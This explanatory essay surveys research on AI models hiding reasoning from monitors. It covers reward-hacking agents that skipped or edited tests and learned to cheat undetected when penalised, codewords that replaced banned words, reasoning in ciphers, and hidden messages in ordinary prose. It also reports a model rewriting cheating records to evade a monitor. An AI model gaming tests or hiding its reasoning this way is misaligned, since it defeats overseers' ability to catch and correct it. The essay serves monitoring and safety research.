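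The researcher could test whether the word's meaning matters by replacing it and letting the model continue from there. If "watchers" belongs to a register, replacing it with "graders" should make little difference, but replacing it with "gardeners" should disrupt the reasoning. If "marinade" is noise, replacing it with any word or deleting it should make little difference. Even a good synonym would break a code that depends on the exact words, which is the idea behind the paraphrasing defence.

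The results of deleting unusual words from a model's reasoning are hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely reduced a model's performance. If a model also performs well without "marinade", the word may be no more dispensable than the rest of its reasoning. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of ordinary words. Jozdien also points out that a model may do worse after a deletion merely because the edited text no longer looks like its own writing, even if it didn't need the deleted words.

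None of these experiments would show whether the model was trying to hide something. To test that, researchers need to change only the model's reason for hiding. OpenAI and Apollo have built a test that comes close. In one version, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would stop its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below it would. During training, the model reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. If "illusions" or "vantage" became more frequent in the same comparison only when the model had a motive to deceive, that would be much better evidence of a deliberate code than a strange-looking transcript.

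A model that wanted a secret code would have little reason to choose such conspicuous words. One reader of 1a3orn's post points out that a plan can be firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. A free choice among these eight words can carry three bits of information, and nobody would notice it. 1a3orn replies that the choice is not really free, because a reasonable plan may not be a robust one, and a model that picked "robust" to send a signal could no longer use the word to mean robust.

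## What happens when training penalises visible intent

Strange words appeared in o3's reasoning even though it faced no known penalty for using plain English. Polari speakers and writers under censorship had a stronger reason to change their words, because plain language could get them arrested or banned. Researchers have put language models in a similar position by lowering their reward when their reasoning reveals something the developer doesn't want.

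### Catching a model that cheats

The best-known experiments are in OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They examined reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. People do this too. When the government of Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail in 1902, some people began farming rats.

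OpenAI was training a reasoning model that was better at hard problems than its o3-mini. It gave the model programming tasks and rewarded code that passed a set of tests. The model found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing program skip them.

Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor the stronger model. One version of the monitor read only that model's actions and outputs, while another also read its chain of thought. A simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers knew what each version had missed. The monitor caught 60 per cent of the cheating without the chain of thought and 95 per cent with it. The difference was larger for ending the program early, where the figures were 40 and 93 per cent.

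The second monitor did so well because the model often wrote down what it was going to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) quotes it as thinking "Let's hack".

### Making the monitor part of the reward

A developer might hope to stop an AI from cheating by penalising any plan to cheat that a monitor spots. To test this, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks and made cheating easy. The agent could edit the tests, although this was against its instructions. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the originals. This time the monitor read only the chain of thought.

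Without a penalty, the agent cheated more as training went on and wrote openly about doing so. By halfway through, the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating. The researchers then trained another agent that earned its reward only if the code passed and the monitor raised no alarm. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share the monitor caught fell to almost zero.

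OpenAI published an example from each agent. The unpenalised agent wrote that it could skip all the tests, then did so. The penalised agent wrote at length about a counter that seemed to increase at the wrong moment, then removed the check from the test. Its reasoning ended by mentioning a "test adapted to behavior" as an alternative to a proper fix, which might have made a careful reader suspicious.

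Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheating could escape detection only because their monitor could read only the agent's reasoning. A monitor with access to the agent's edits would have detected it much more easily. The experiment also doesn't show an agent inventing a code. Removing a check from a test takes little thought, so the agent could leave the plan out of its reasoning altogether. More complicated cheating might require a written plan. The researchers suggest that, with enough training, an agent could learn to write such plans in a language that a monitor can't read, but they did not observe this.

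### Why the cheating survives

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard task. It solves the task honestly in 5, fails in 43, cheats openly in 50, and cheats without mentioning it in 2. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, 57 attempts earn it and training mainly reinforces open cheating.

If the reward also requires the monitor's approval, the 50 open cheats earn nothing. Only the 5 honest solutions and the 2 silent cheats are still rewarded. All 7 get the same reward because they passed the tests and their reasoning looked harmless, so training makes both honest work and silent cheating more common. As Baker and colleagues point out, the balance between them depends on which is easier to learn and earns more reward. On hard tasks, the balance may well favour silent cheating.

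This explains how the penalised agent could become more honest and harder to catch at the same time. Early in training the penalty brought only benefits, but about a quarter of the way through, hidden cheating began to increase quickly. A developer with no independent way to detect cheating would have seen more passed tests and fewer alarms, and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

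*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports a similar pattern in later experiments. A model working on programming problems cheated less for about the first 400 training steps, then resumed cheating once its reasoning no longer revealed it.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and Engels (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against several monitors. The model learned to evade even very accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic mistakes. Monitors that gave the model more information to learn from suppressed cheating better, but the model also evaded them more often. Adding easier problems to the training could reduce cheating, perhaps because honest solutions then earn the reward more often.

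Wong and Engels also had some success with penalties. They used what they had learned to build better monitors for two other kinds of task: medical conversations in which the model flattered users, and biographies in which it invented facts. Penalties based on some of these monitors brought the misbehaviour back down to its level before training. So penalising what a monitor catches doesn't always lead to hidden misbehaviour, though it is hard to predict when it will.

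### Banning particular words

Baker and colleagues' agent could leave its plan unwritten. Skaf and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a model needs the words that the developer penalises. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for a right answer:

reward = task reward − penalty for banned words

The monitor was a program that searched the reasoning for a list of words and symbols. In the first experiment, a small model had to multiply two numbers, and the researchers penalised the asterisk it used as a multiplication sign. Each time they penalised a notation, the model switched to another that anyone could still follow. It first replaced the asterisk with "times". When they banned that and several related words, it used a raised dot. When they extended the list to about 70 terms, it used a symbol that looks almost the same as the original asterisk but that a computer treats as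 a different character.

In the second experiment, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without writing "heads" or "tails". In one successful run it wrote "R" and "L" instead, and in other runs it settled on different pairs of letters. These letters have no obvious connection with the sides of a coin, so a reader would have to work out their meaning from the context, but this would not be difficult because the task has only two possible states.

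Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model was using the letters. They wrote the first line of its reasoning for it, with the same letter every time, however the coin landed. The letter was therefore wrong about half the time, and the model's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55. When they inserted the same line without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98 per cent, so the model was relying on the information in the letter.

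The third experiment used stories about what different characters knew. The researchers penalised a model for writing certain characters' names, then tested it on stories containing names they had never penalised. The model had learned to avoid names more generally, so it used these less too, replacing them with nicknames, initials, lower-case spellings, general nouns, Chinese characters or nonsense syllables.

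Some of the replacements were easy to read, such as "Addy", which looks like a nickname for Addison. Others looked more like confusion than a code. In one case, the model decided a name in the question was a typo and reasoned about a different character. The researchers did not repeat the coin experiment's test here, so the evidence that the model relied on these replacements is weaker. It comes mainly from the model's scores, which fell when it first stopped using names and recovered as the replacements appeared.

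All of these disguises, like "seggs" on TikTok, can defeat a filter that looks for exact words, but they would probably be much less effective against a language model. Arbitrary codes were also hard for the model to find. Only one of the three final coin runs fully succeeded, and the model learned faster when the researchers suggested a substitution. Skaf and colleagues worry that a penalty for something minor, such as swearing, could teach a model to hide more dangerous reasoning. Their experiment shows a habit spreading from some names to others, which is a much smaller step.

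### Whether this is like censorship

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to disguise its text without the model knowing or choosing anything, whereas an author using Aesopian language knew that a censor would read the text and chose a disguise. Nobody told Skaf and colleagues' model to hide the names of the coin's sides. Its attempts varied, and training made the ones that scored well more likely.

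Models have had much more trouble controlling their reasoning deliberately. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, an OpenAI study found that reasoning models almost always failed when asked to do so. In one example, OpenAI told GPT-5.2 Thinking not to use the word "XOR" (a logical operation) in its reasoning, and the model used it three times before it noticed. By contrast, a far smaller model had learned through training to avoid banned words without being told about them.

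Anthropic saw copies of Mythos 5 adopt a "disguised vocabulary". These copies came closer to the human case, because they thought a filter was monitoring them and deliberately disguised their wording.

Loseff's "internal censor" is a closer match for Baker and colleagues' agent, whose incriminating sentences disappeared before any monitor could read them. An author who cuts a sentence still remembers it, but the experiment doesn't show whether anything like the missing plan remained inside the agent.

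### The advice to leave reasoning alone, and its costs

OpenAI recommends that developers avoid strong pressure on the chains of thought of their most advanced models. The blogger thezvi says more bluntly in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train a model on its results and never on whatever they use to detect misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's advice against training reasoning to "look nice" has the same purpose.

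A model may be better able to evade a monitor if it can learn from the monitor's verdicts. In a test described in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic asked the model to rewrite records of cheating so that a training monitor would be less likely to flag them. With one attempt and no feedback, the model got none of the cases below the level that Anthropic treats as a severe problem, but it succeeded with about 40 per cent of them when it had up to 50 attempts and could learn from the monitor's reasoning.

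A developer who follows the advice gives up the extra honest solutions that Baker and colleagues' penalty produced. Unrestricted reasoning may also contain material that users shouldn't see, such as details about a dangerous chemical that the model withholds from its answer. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise the reasoning for users, which leaves the original untouched.

A monitor can also reject suspicious attempts without affecting the reward, but this takes more compute and may leave the developer without a usable solution. Halfway through training, the unpenalised agent in Baker and colleagues' study often failed to produce a single acceptable solution in 32 tries.

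Baker and colleagues call such sacrifices a "monitorability tax". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. The tax in this case is the extra computing the smaller model needs to produce each answer. Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once.

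The rule may also be too broad. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* tested a reward that trains the chain of thought to reveal more about the model's output. This kept the reasoning monitorable and greatly reduced or prevented cheating.

In the same paper, monitors became much less accurate on two kinds of mathematical task even when the reward ignored the reasoning, but OpenAI found no substantial decline over two of its large training runs. A model has one less reason to hide its intentions when the reward ignores its reasoning, but that reasoning may still become less informative.

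### Accidental pressure

Anthropic has a policy of not training models against monitors that read their reasoning, but a technical error gave the reward code access to that reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some science and mathematics. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it could have affected their ability to keep secrets.

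Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier incidents. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem.

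OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. Its automated graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs, including 1.5 per cent of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no measurable effect on the graders' scores or on how easily monitors could read the models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes this finding as moderately strong evidence that little harm occurred.

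But Redwood also describes a harm that OpenAI's measurements could have missed. If a model had mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand affected attempts, and the grader had marked it down each time, the model might have learned to stop mentioning it. The rest of its reasoning could have stayed the same, so a general score would not have changed. Redwood puts the chance that the training made OpenAI's models suppress such admissions at perhaps 3 per cent.

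Redwood suspects that indirect pressure, such as from training a model's answers, matters more than these accidents. A model trained on an earlier model's text could also learn habits of concealment from it. Developers can at least test for direct exposure by changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to build a fairly reliable process for catching the faulty tasks.

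## Tests of reasoning in 28 ciphers

Baker and colleagues suggested that an agent might eventually learn to write its plans in a language that its monitor can't read. For a complicated plan, this would help the agent only if it could still think clearly in that language. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) tested whether models can do this in *All Code, No Thought*. They chose 28 ciphers, counting translated and compressed text as well as encrypted text. For each cipher, they prompted up to ten models to write their reasoning in it, and also fine-tuned them on examples, then measured how accurately the models solved mathematics problems.

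The models could reason accurately in well-known ciphers such as rot13, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. But even the most advanced models struggled in less familiar ones. Their reasoning could be significantly less accurate even in a cipher that they could translate accurately into English. Guo and colleagues conclude that ciphers may not be an effective way for current models to evade a monitor that reads their reasoning. They did not ask the models to make the text look innocent, so their results don't cover reasoning disguised as ordinary prose.

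### Reading a cipher and thinking in it

A model that gets a problem wrong in cipher may not know the cipher, or it may know the cipher but lose track of the problem while using it. Guo and colleagues tested translation separately to distinguish these two causes. If a model can translate a ciphered passage correctly into English but can't do mathematics in the same cipher, not knowing the cipher doesn't explain its failure.

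Reasoning in a cipher takes more than translation, because the model has to work out each step, write it in cipher, and read it back correctly before taking the next one. A mistake in any step can spoil all the later ones.

Older models were worse at writing ciphers than reading them, even when the task involved no reasoning. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence, but encoded likely sentences in rot13 correctly only 21 per cent of the time.

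*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a report on a one-week student project, suggests a possible reason why reasoning in code is difficult. Putting thoughts into an unusual form may take up some of the computation the model would otherwise use to solve the problem.

An experiment by Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, is consistent with this. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in rot13 and answer in English. They used the logit lens, which estimates what the model would write if it stopped at an earlier layer. In the middle-to-late layers, the most likely word tended to be the English version of the word the model was about to write in rot13. The model seems to have worked in English and converted the result to rot13 in its last layers.

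Fang and Marks used these English words to reconstruct much of the reasoning without relying on the cipher's key. They warn that this may not work for other codes. They made their training examples by enciphering the model's own English reasoning, which may have encouraged it to keep working in English internally. A model that developed a code through reinforcement learning might not keep working in English.

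Researchers have found a similar gap in natural languages. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports that the language a model reasons in affects its performance on long problems more than the language of the question does. Earlier research on short chains of thought had found instead that understanding the question was the main obstacle. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) cites newer work that also attributes much of the gap to misunderstood questions. Because these results conflict, a poor score in an unfamiliar language or cipher is hard to interpret without a separate test of comprehension.

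### Why rot13 is easier than its neighbours

Guo and colleagues found that models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in their pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. But common ciphers might also be simpler, which could explain the correlation. Shift ciphers allow a fairer comparison because they differ only in how far they move each letter.

Some shifts are much more common than others. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that people on internet forums use rot13, a shift of 13, to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, while shifts of one and three appear in tutorials. McCoy and colleagues report that a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. They gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both shifts. It correctly decoded the rot13 version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the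 beginning," but for the shift of 12 it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

GPT-4 showed the same pattern with Pig Latin, the children's secret language. It translated sentences into the most common form with 42 per cent accuracy, but into a rare variant with only 23 per cent accuracy.

A model may do well in a familiar cipher partly because it has memorised how common words look in it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o handled ordinary English words well in a cipher that shifts each letter by three, but did worse with nonsense words. The rule is the same for both, but the model could not have seen the nonsense words in cipher before. Polari speakers probably relied on memory too, learning *riah* as a word for "hair" rather than reversing the spelling each time.

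Memory probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Base64Bench*, a test of a common format for representing computer data as text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded or decoded the text perfectly 75.9 per cent of the time without written reasoning or tools, which suggests that it had learned some of the procedure. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) gave six models tasks in which some words stood for others. The models did slightly but consistently better when the substitutions were reversible than when they were not, so they could partly work out an unfamiliar code from examples.

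*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but was still more accurate when the right answer was a likely piece of text. A monitor with this weakness might produce a fluent but wrong translation, as GPT-4 did in the apocalypse example.

### What more training adds

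Guo and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate how well a model reasons in cipher to the amount of fine-tuning data. Performance improved slowly with more data, so a developer or attacker might need a great many examples to train a model to reason well in a rare cipher.

Fang and Marks first prompted four open models to reason in rot13, the cipher that models know best. None could do so legibly, even when asked for the capital of Hawaii, though Claude 3.5 Haiku could respond correctly. They then used 85,500 examples to teach rot13 to a 70-billion-parameter model and tested it on 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. For a question about the first American woman in space, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. In its ciphered reasoning, it correctly identified the person 73.5 per cent of the time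 and the state 83.7 per cent. These are good results for a model that reasoned entirely in cipher, but each question needed only two intermediate steps.

Changing a model's reasoning from one common language to another seems much easier. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Gurgurov and colleagues, who trained models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish and reported little loss of performance. The models' earlier training probably included a lot of text in all four languages, so the new training mainly had to change which language they used.

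Rewarding a model for using a code doesn't guarantee that the code will be useful. In the student project, researchers rewarded a small model for reaching right answers while using as many emojis as possible in its reasoning. They hoped it would represent five apples with five apple emojis. Instead it repeated the emojis from the example in its instructions. Skaf and colleagues had more success with their coin problem, but that code needed only two symbols.

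### Why familiarity also helps the monitor

If a cipher is common enough online for an agent to reason in it, the monitor has probably learned to read it too, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Monitoring is also easier, since the monitor has to understand the reasoning but doesn't have to produce it. Guo and colleagues' models could read ciphers in which they reasoned badly.

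Ciphers are a poor way for an agent to hide a long calculation. The agent can reason well in a familiar cipher, but the monitor can probably read it too. A rare cipher may be harder for the monitor to read, but the agent will also have more trouble reasoning in it.

An agent can evade its monitor more easily if the monitor is much weaker. Developers may choose a small model as a monitor because it is cheap to run, but that model might be unable to read a cipher that the agent has learned. They could partly solve this problem with an ordinary decoding program, which can reverse a known cipher without guessing likely sentences.

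Enciphered text can also trigger safety filters. In April 2026 Sweigart sent several chat models a harmless sentence in rot13 for *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*. He reports that even fast models that don't reason at length could understand such text. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no answer because its safety filters paused the chat. Such a filter would produce false alarms, but a developer could use it to find ciphered reasoning that no monitor can yet read.

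Given the link with pretraining data, developers could also make it harder for their models to reason in unusual ciphers by leaving text in those ciphers out of that data. But a monitor trained on the same data would be worse at reading the ciphers, so the developer might need to train it on them separately.

### Fluency in people and models

A new Polari speaker could start with about twenty words and improve over years of conversation with friends. A model instead learns from text that people have already written. It can reason in rot13 partly because many forum users have written in rot13 to hide spoilers. Few people have written at length in rare ciphers, so a model has to practice those through fine-tuning.

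Polari was also an easier code, because its speakers replaced only some of their words, whereas a letter cipher changes almost every word. They could decide in English what to say before putting part of it into Polari. A model can't finish a long calculation before it starts writing, because it needs the text as its working memory. The closest human equivalent would be doing long division aloud entirely in Polari, and few speakers could have done that with the 20 or 30 words they had in common.

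This difference limits what we can infer about AI from human codes. Thieves and Polari speakers talked fluently in private vocabularies about subjects they knew well, but they didn't need to solve hard problems in them.

### What mathematics scores can and can't measure

Mathematics is a convenient test because the answers are easy to check and many problems take several steps. But a harmful plan can be much simpler, as it was for Baker and colleagues' penalised agent. A model could also work mostly in English and encipher only the incriminating sentence, which might barely affect its accuracy. The monitor would detect that something was hidden but might not be able to identify what.

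Disguised text also lowers models' performance outside mathematics. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja et al., 2026) changed the spelling in linguistics puzzles so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about the languages. The best reasoning models' scores fell from about 0.59 to 0.48. This is only indirect evidence about ciphered reasoning, because the researchers disguised only the questions and the models could still reason in plain English.

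Guo and colleagues also chose the ciphers. Reinforcement learning might instead lead a model to a code that suits it better than any of the 28. Their scaling laws describe learning from examples, so we can't use them to predict how quickly a model would find such a code.

The models they tested are also no longer the most advanced. The student project used two somewhat newer ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, though it tested unusual styles of reasoning and not ciphers. The models had to reason in rhyme, in short words, with a small vocabulary or only in numbers. The researchers compared each result with the model's accuracy when it reasoned freely and when it answered immediately:

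share of benefit kept = (restricted − immediate) / (free − immediate)

Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of problems when it reasons freely, 50 per cent when it answers immediately and 60 per cent when it reasons in a cipher. Reasoning in the cipher adds 10 points, a quarter of the 40 that free reasoning adds. Most of the 60 per cent comes from problems the model could solve without writing anything down.

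Both models did better with nearly every restriction than with no reasoning. The exception was reasoning only in numbers, where they often gave an intermediate number as the final answer. But the restricted text may not have contained much of the reasoning. Both models also improved when the researchers repeated the question several times, which suggests that extra text can help a model even if it adds no new information.

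Newer models may be better at reasoning in unusual forms. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues report that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected. Neither result shows that current models can calculate in a rare cipher, which takes more than following instructions about style.

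OpenAI also found that models that are better at predicting text reason better without a chain of thought. Such a model could score well in a rare cipher even if the ciphered text did not help it reason, because it could solve more of the problems internally. Anyone repeating Guo and colleagues' experiment on models from late 2026 would therefore need to report each model's score without written reasoning alongside its score in cipher.

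## Tests of messages and reasoning hidden in ordinary prose

A monitor that can't read a page of rot13 can still tell that it has a hidden meaning, but it has no such clue when a message is hidden in ordinary-looking prose. In 1984 the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this problem as a contest between a warden and two prisoners, accomplices in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters, which his agents carry, but only if he can read everything. So the prisoners have to convey the plan in letters that look innocent to him.

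The idea came from arms control. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union check how many of 1,000 silos contained Minuteman missiles without learning which ones. The messages would have needed digital signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could also carry hidden information, which might have revealed where the missiles were.

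### How much a hidden message shows

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's problem into a statistical test. He assumed that the warden knows how often each possible text occurs in innocent letters, and how often it occurs in letters with a hidden message. The warden reads a letter and decides which kind it is. He can make two mistakes, accusing an innocent writer or missing a hidden message. How well he can avoid them depends on the relative entropy, D, between the two kinds of text:

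D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability of the text x in innocent letters, Q(x) is its probability in letters with a hidden message, and Σ means adding the terms for all possible texts. If D is zero, the two kinds of letter are statistically identical and the warden can only guess. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure. The larger D is, the easier the hidden message is to detect.

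Suppose writers choose "start" over "begin" 80 per cent of the time when either word would fit. A prisoner hides a message in this choice and ends up using each word half the time. The term for "start" is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.542, and the term for "begin" is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −0.264. D is the sum of the two terms, about 0.278 bits per choice.

After ten choices, if the warden raised the alarm whenever "start" appeared six times or fewer, he would accuse 12 per cent of innocent writers and miss 17 per cent of hidden messages. After 100 choices, an innocent writer will have used "start" about 80 times and the prisoner about 50 times. If the warden then raised the alarm at 65 or fewer, he would accuse about three innocent writers in 10,000 and miss about one hidden message in 1,000. In the long run, if he accepts a fixed rate of false accusations, his chance of missing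 the message halves with roughly every 3.6 further choices. These figures assume that the choices are independent.

The prisoner could avoid detection by keeping the normal 80/20 split, but each choice could then carry at most about 0.72 bits instead of one bit. The same limit applies to the suggestion that a model could hide three bits in a choice among eight adjectives such as "robust" and "sound". The model could do this without changing its style only if it normally used all eight equally often.

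Cachin warned that his definition is only as good as its model of normal text. A perfectly encrypted message looks exactly like random bits, so it would be perfectly secure under the definition if prisoners normally sent each other random bits, but no warden would allow that.

### When nobody knows what normal looks like

Unlike the warden, who knows what innocent letters look like, a monitor reading a language model's reasoning has no reference for innocent reasoning. Anwar and colleagues point out that to collect a sample of it, a researcher must already be able to tell which reasoning is innocent. A sample from a different model may not help, because normal reasoning varies so much between models. Unusual words aren't enough to show that a model is hiding something, and nobody has shown that o3's "marinade" concealed anything.

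They therefore measure what a text enables its readers to do. They compare a receiver, which may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Both attempt a task with and without the suspect text:

usable information = score with the text − score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

Suppose that the receiver and the sentinel each solve 40 per cent of a set of problems unaided. With the text, the receiver solves 90 per cent and the sentinel 50 per cent. The text raises the receiver's score by 50 points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 40 points. Dividing by the receiver's 50 gives a normalised gap of 0.8, so the sentinel could not use 80 per cent of what the text offered the receiver.

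Current models are not good enough at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues had to create their own examples. They trained models to track a coin using code words, much as Skaf and colleagues had done. The normalised gap was about zero when the sentinel was a copy of the receiver. It was 0.92 when the receiver had learned the larger of two sets of code words and the sentinel had learned none.

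Researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher while planting a backdoor, or secret weakness, in a program. The gap grew with the number of training examples and was smaller when the monitor was an ordinary GPT-4.1 than when it was a GPT-5 model. This may be because models from the same family share patterns that help them decode each other's text. If so, developers might do well to monitor an agent with a model from its own family. But GPT-5's stricter safety training could also explain the difference.

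A text can convey something indirectly without producing a gap. In another experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications and then predicted the decision from the summary alone. In the biased data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always approved, but the researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh ones positively. It predicted the decision correctly about 88 per cent of the time, but an ordinary model reading the same summaries did about as well. The tone revealed the decision to any capable reader, so under this definition it was not steganography.

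A positive gap doesn't prove that a model is hiding something, because the sentinel may be less capable than the receiver. Repeating the test with stronger sentinels helps rule this out. The auditor also has to choose the right task. When the researchers enciphered the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers alone, the sentinel could still use the reasoning to solve the problems, so the gap was near zero. But the gap was large when the task was to spot remarks showing that the model knew it was being evaluated.

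A model could also defeat the test by pretending not to understand its own text, or by waiting to act on the information until after the test. Anwar and colleagues nevertheless prefer this approach to paraphrasing, partly because some codes still work after the text is reworded.

### Messages first, reasoning second

Capability tests measure whether a model can hide something when told to. In 2025 Artur Zolkowski and colleagues reported that leading models could not pass short messages unnoticed under standard conditions, but could with extra help. The researchers also had models track a series of changes of direction while appearing to answer an unrelated question. GPT-4.5 gave the right final direction 75.6 per cent of the time when it tried to hide its reasoning by one method, compared with 72.1 per cent when it did not try to hide it. The researchers took this as an early sign of hidden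 reasoning.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel investigated that difference in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026). GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used the same method on seven models of similar ability. Two improved, by 12.1 and 8.5 points. But the instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the task more fully than the ordinary prompt did. When the researchers added that explanation to the ordinary prompt, six of the seven models did better without hiding anything.

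In a larger follow-up, the two models kept advantages of 5.3 and 3.7 points over the improved prompt. But their text did not contain the reasoning, as the researchers could recover the correct steps from it no more often than by chance. Schulz and colleagues suspect that trying to follow the method made the models work through the task one move at a time, though they have not tested this. A model can therefore do better when told to reason secretly, even if it fails to do so.

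Artem Karpov's *NEST* tested whether models could hide a message separately from whether they could reason in secret, which is harder. In the message test, Karpov gave 34 models a sequence of numbers and a method for hiding it in the answer to an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding four digits without a mistake in 54 per cent of its attempts, but it never managed 16. Separate single-digit numbers were much easier, and it hid sequences of eight correctly every time.

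Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acted as the monitor and knew nothing about the method, caught about one in a hundred of Opus 4.5's single-digit sequences. On average, Opus 4.5 hid 55 per cent of the numbers correctly, up from 43 per cent for Opus 4.

Only five models took the reasoning test, in which they had to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes while appearing to answer an unrelated question. Karpov chose problems that each model could usually solve by reasoning openly but not by answering immediately. An attempt counted as a success only if it met four conditions:

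- The hidden answer was correct.
- The monitor noticed nothing.
- The model failed the same problem when it answered immediately.
- The model failed the same problem when it wrote 400 full stops before answering.

Writing full stops gives the model extra computation but can't record any reasoning. Without this control condition, a model might appear to reason secretly when it was only benefiting from the extra computation.

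No model succeeded more than 11 per cent of the time on any kind of problem, and most combinations of model and problem produced no successes. The full stops worked for Claude Opus 4.6 on 128 problems where secret reasoning did not, and secret reasoning never worked where the full stops failed. The monitor tended to catch models that solved the hidden problem, and those that went unnoticed had mostly failed to solve it.

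This is good evidence that these models could not reason secretly by the method they were given, but Karpov didn't train them or let them search for their own method. Refusals also make the models harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to hide messages at all, so we can't tell from this test whether it could have. GPT-5.2 refused too, but in 6 of 644 trials it then hid part of the sequence.

### What happens when researchers train models to do it

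Schulz and colleagues trained models as well as prompting them, and compared steganographic messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning. They turned off the chain of thought and had the models hide their work in the final answer, because models have limited control over their chains of thought and might have failed for that reason alone.

One hidden task was to keep a running total. Another was a shell game, in which the model had to follow a ball under five cups as they changed places. A Transformer can add up a list of numbers without writing down each subtotal, so a correct total doesn't prove that the model used the text to work it out. A correct answer to a long shell game is better evidence, because in theory a model of fixed size can follow only a limited number of moves without recording the ball's position in the text.

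In the first experiment, eight leading models received a description of a method for hiding information in ordinary prose and a few examples. Several could hide a message accurately without looking suspicious. When they had to work out the hidden values themselves, they got the first few right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models computed those first values internally and then wrote them down, which is hiding a message rather than reasoning secretly. To reason secretly, the models would have had to read each hidden value back and use it to find the next.

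Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it hid the correct value only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

Reinforcement learning can fail when a model never happens to do the right thing and so never earns the reward. To remove this obstacle, the researchers fine-tuned six models on answers in which a program had hidden the correct reasoning. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy.

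| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not after 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
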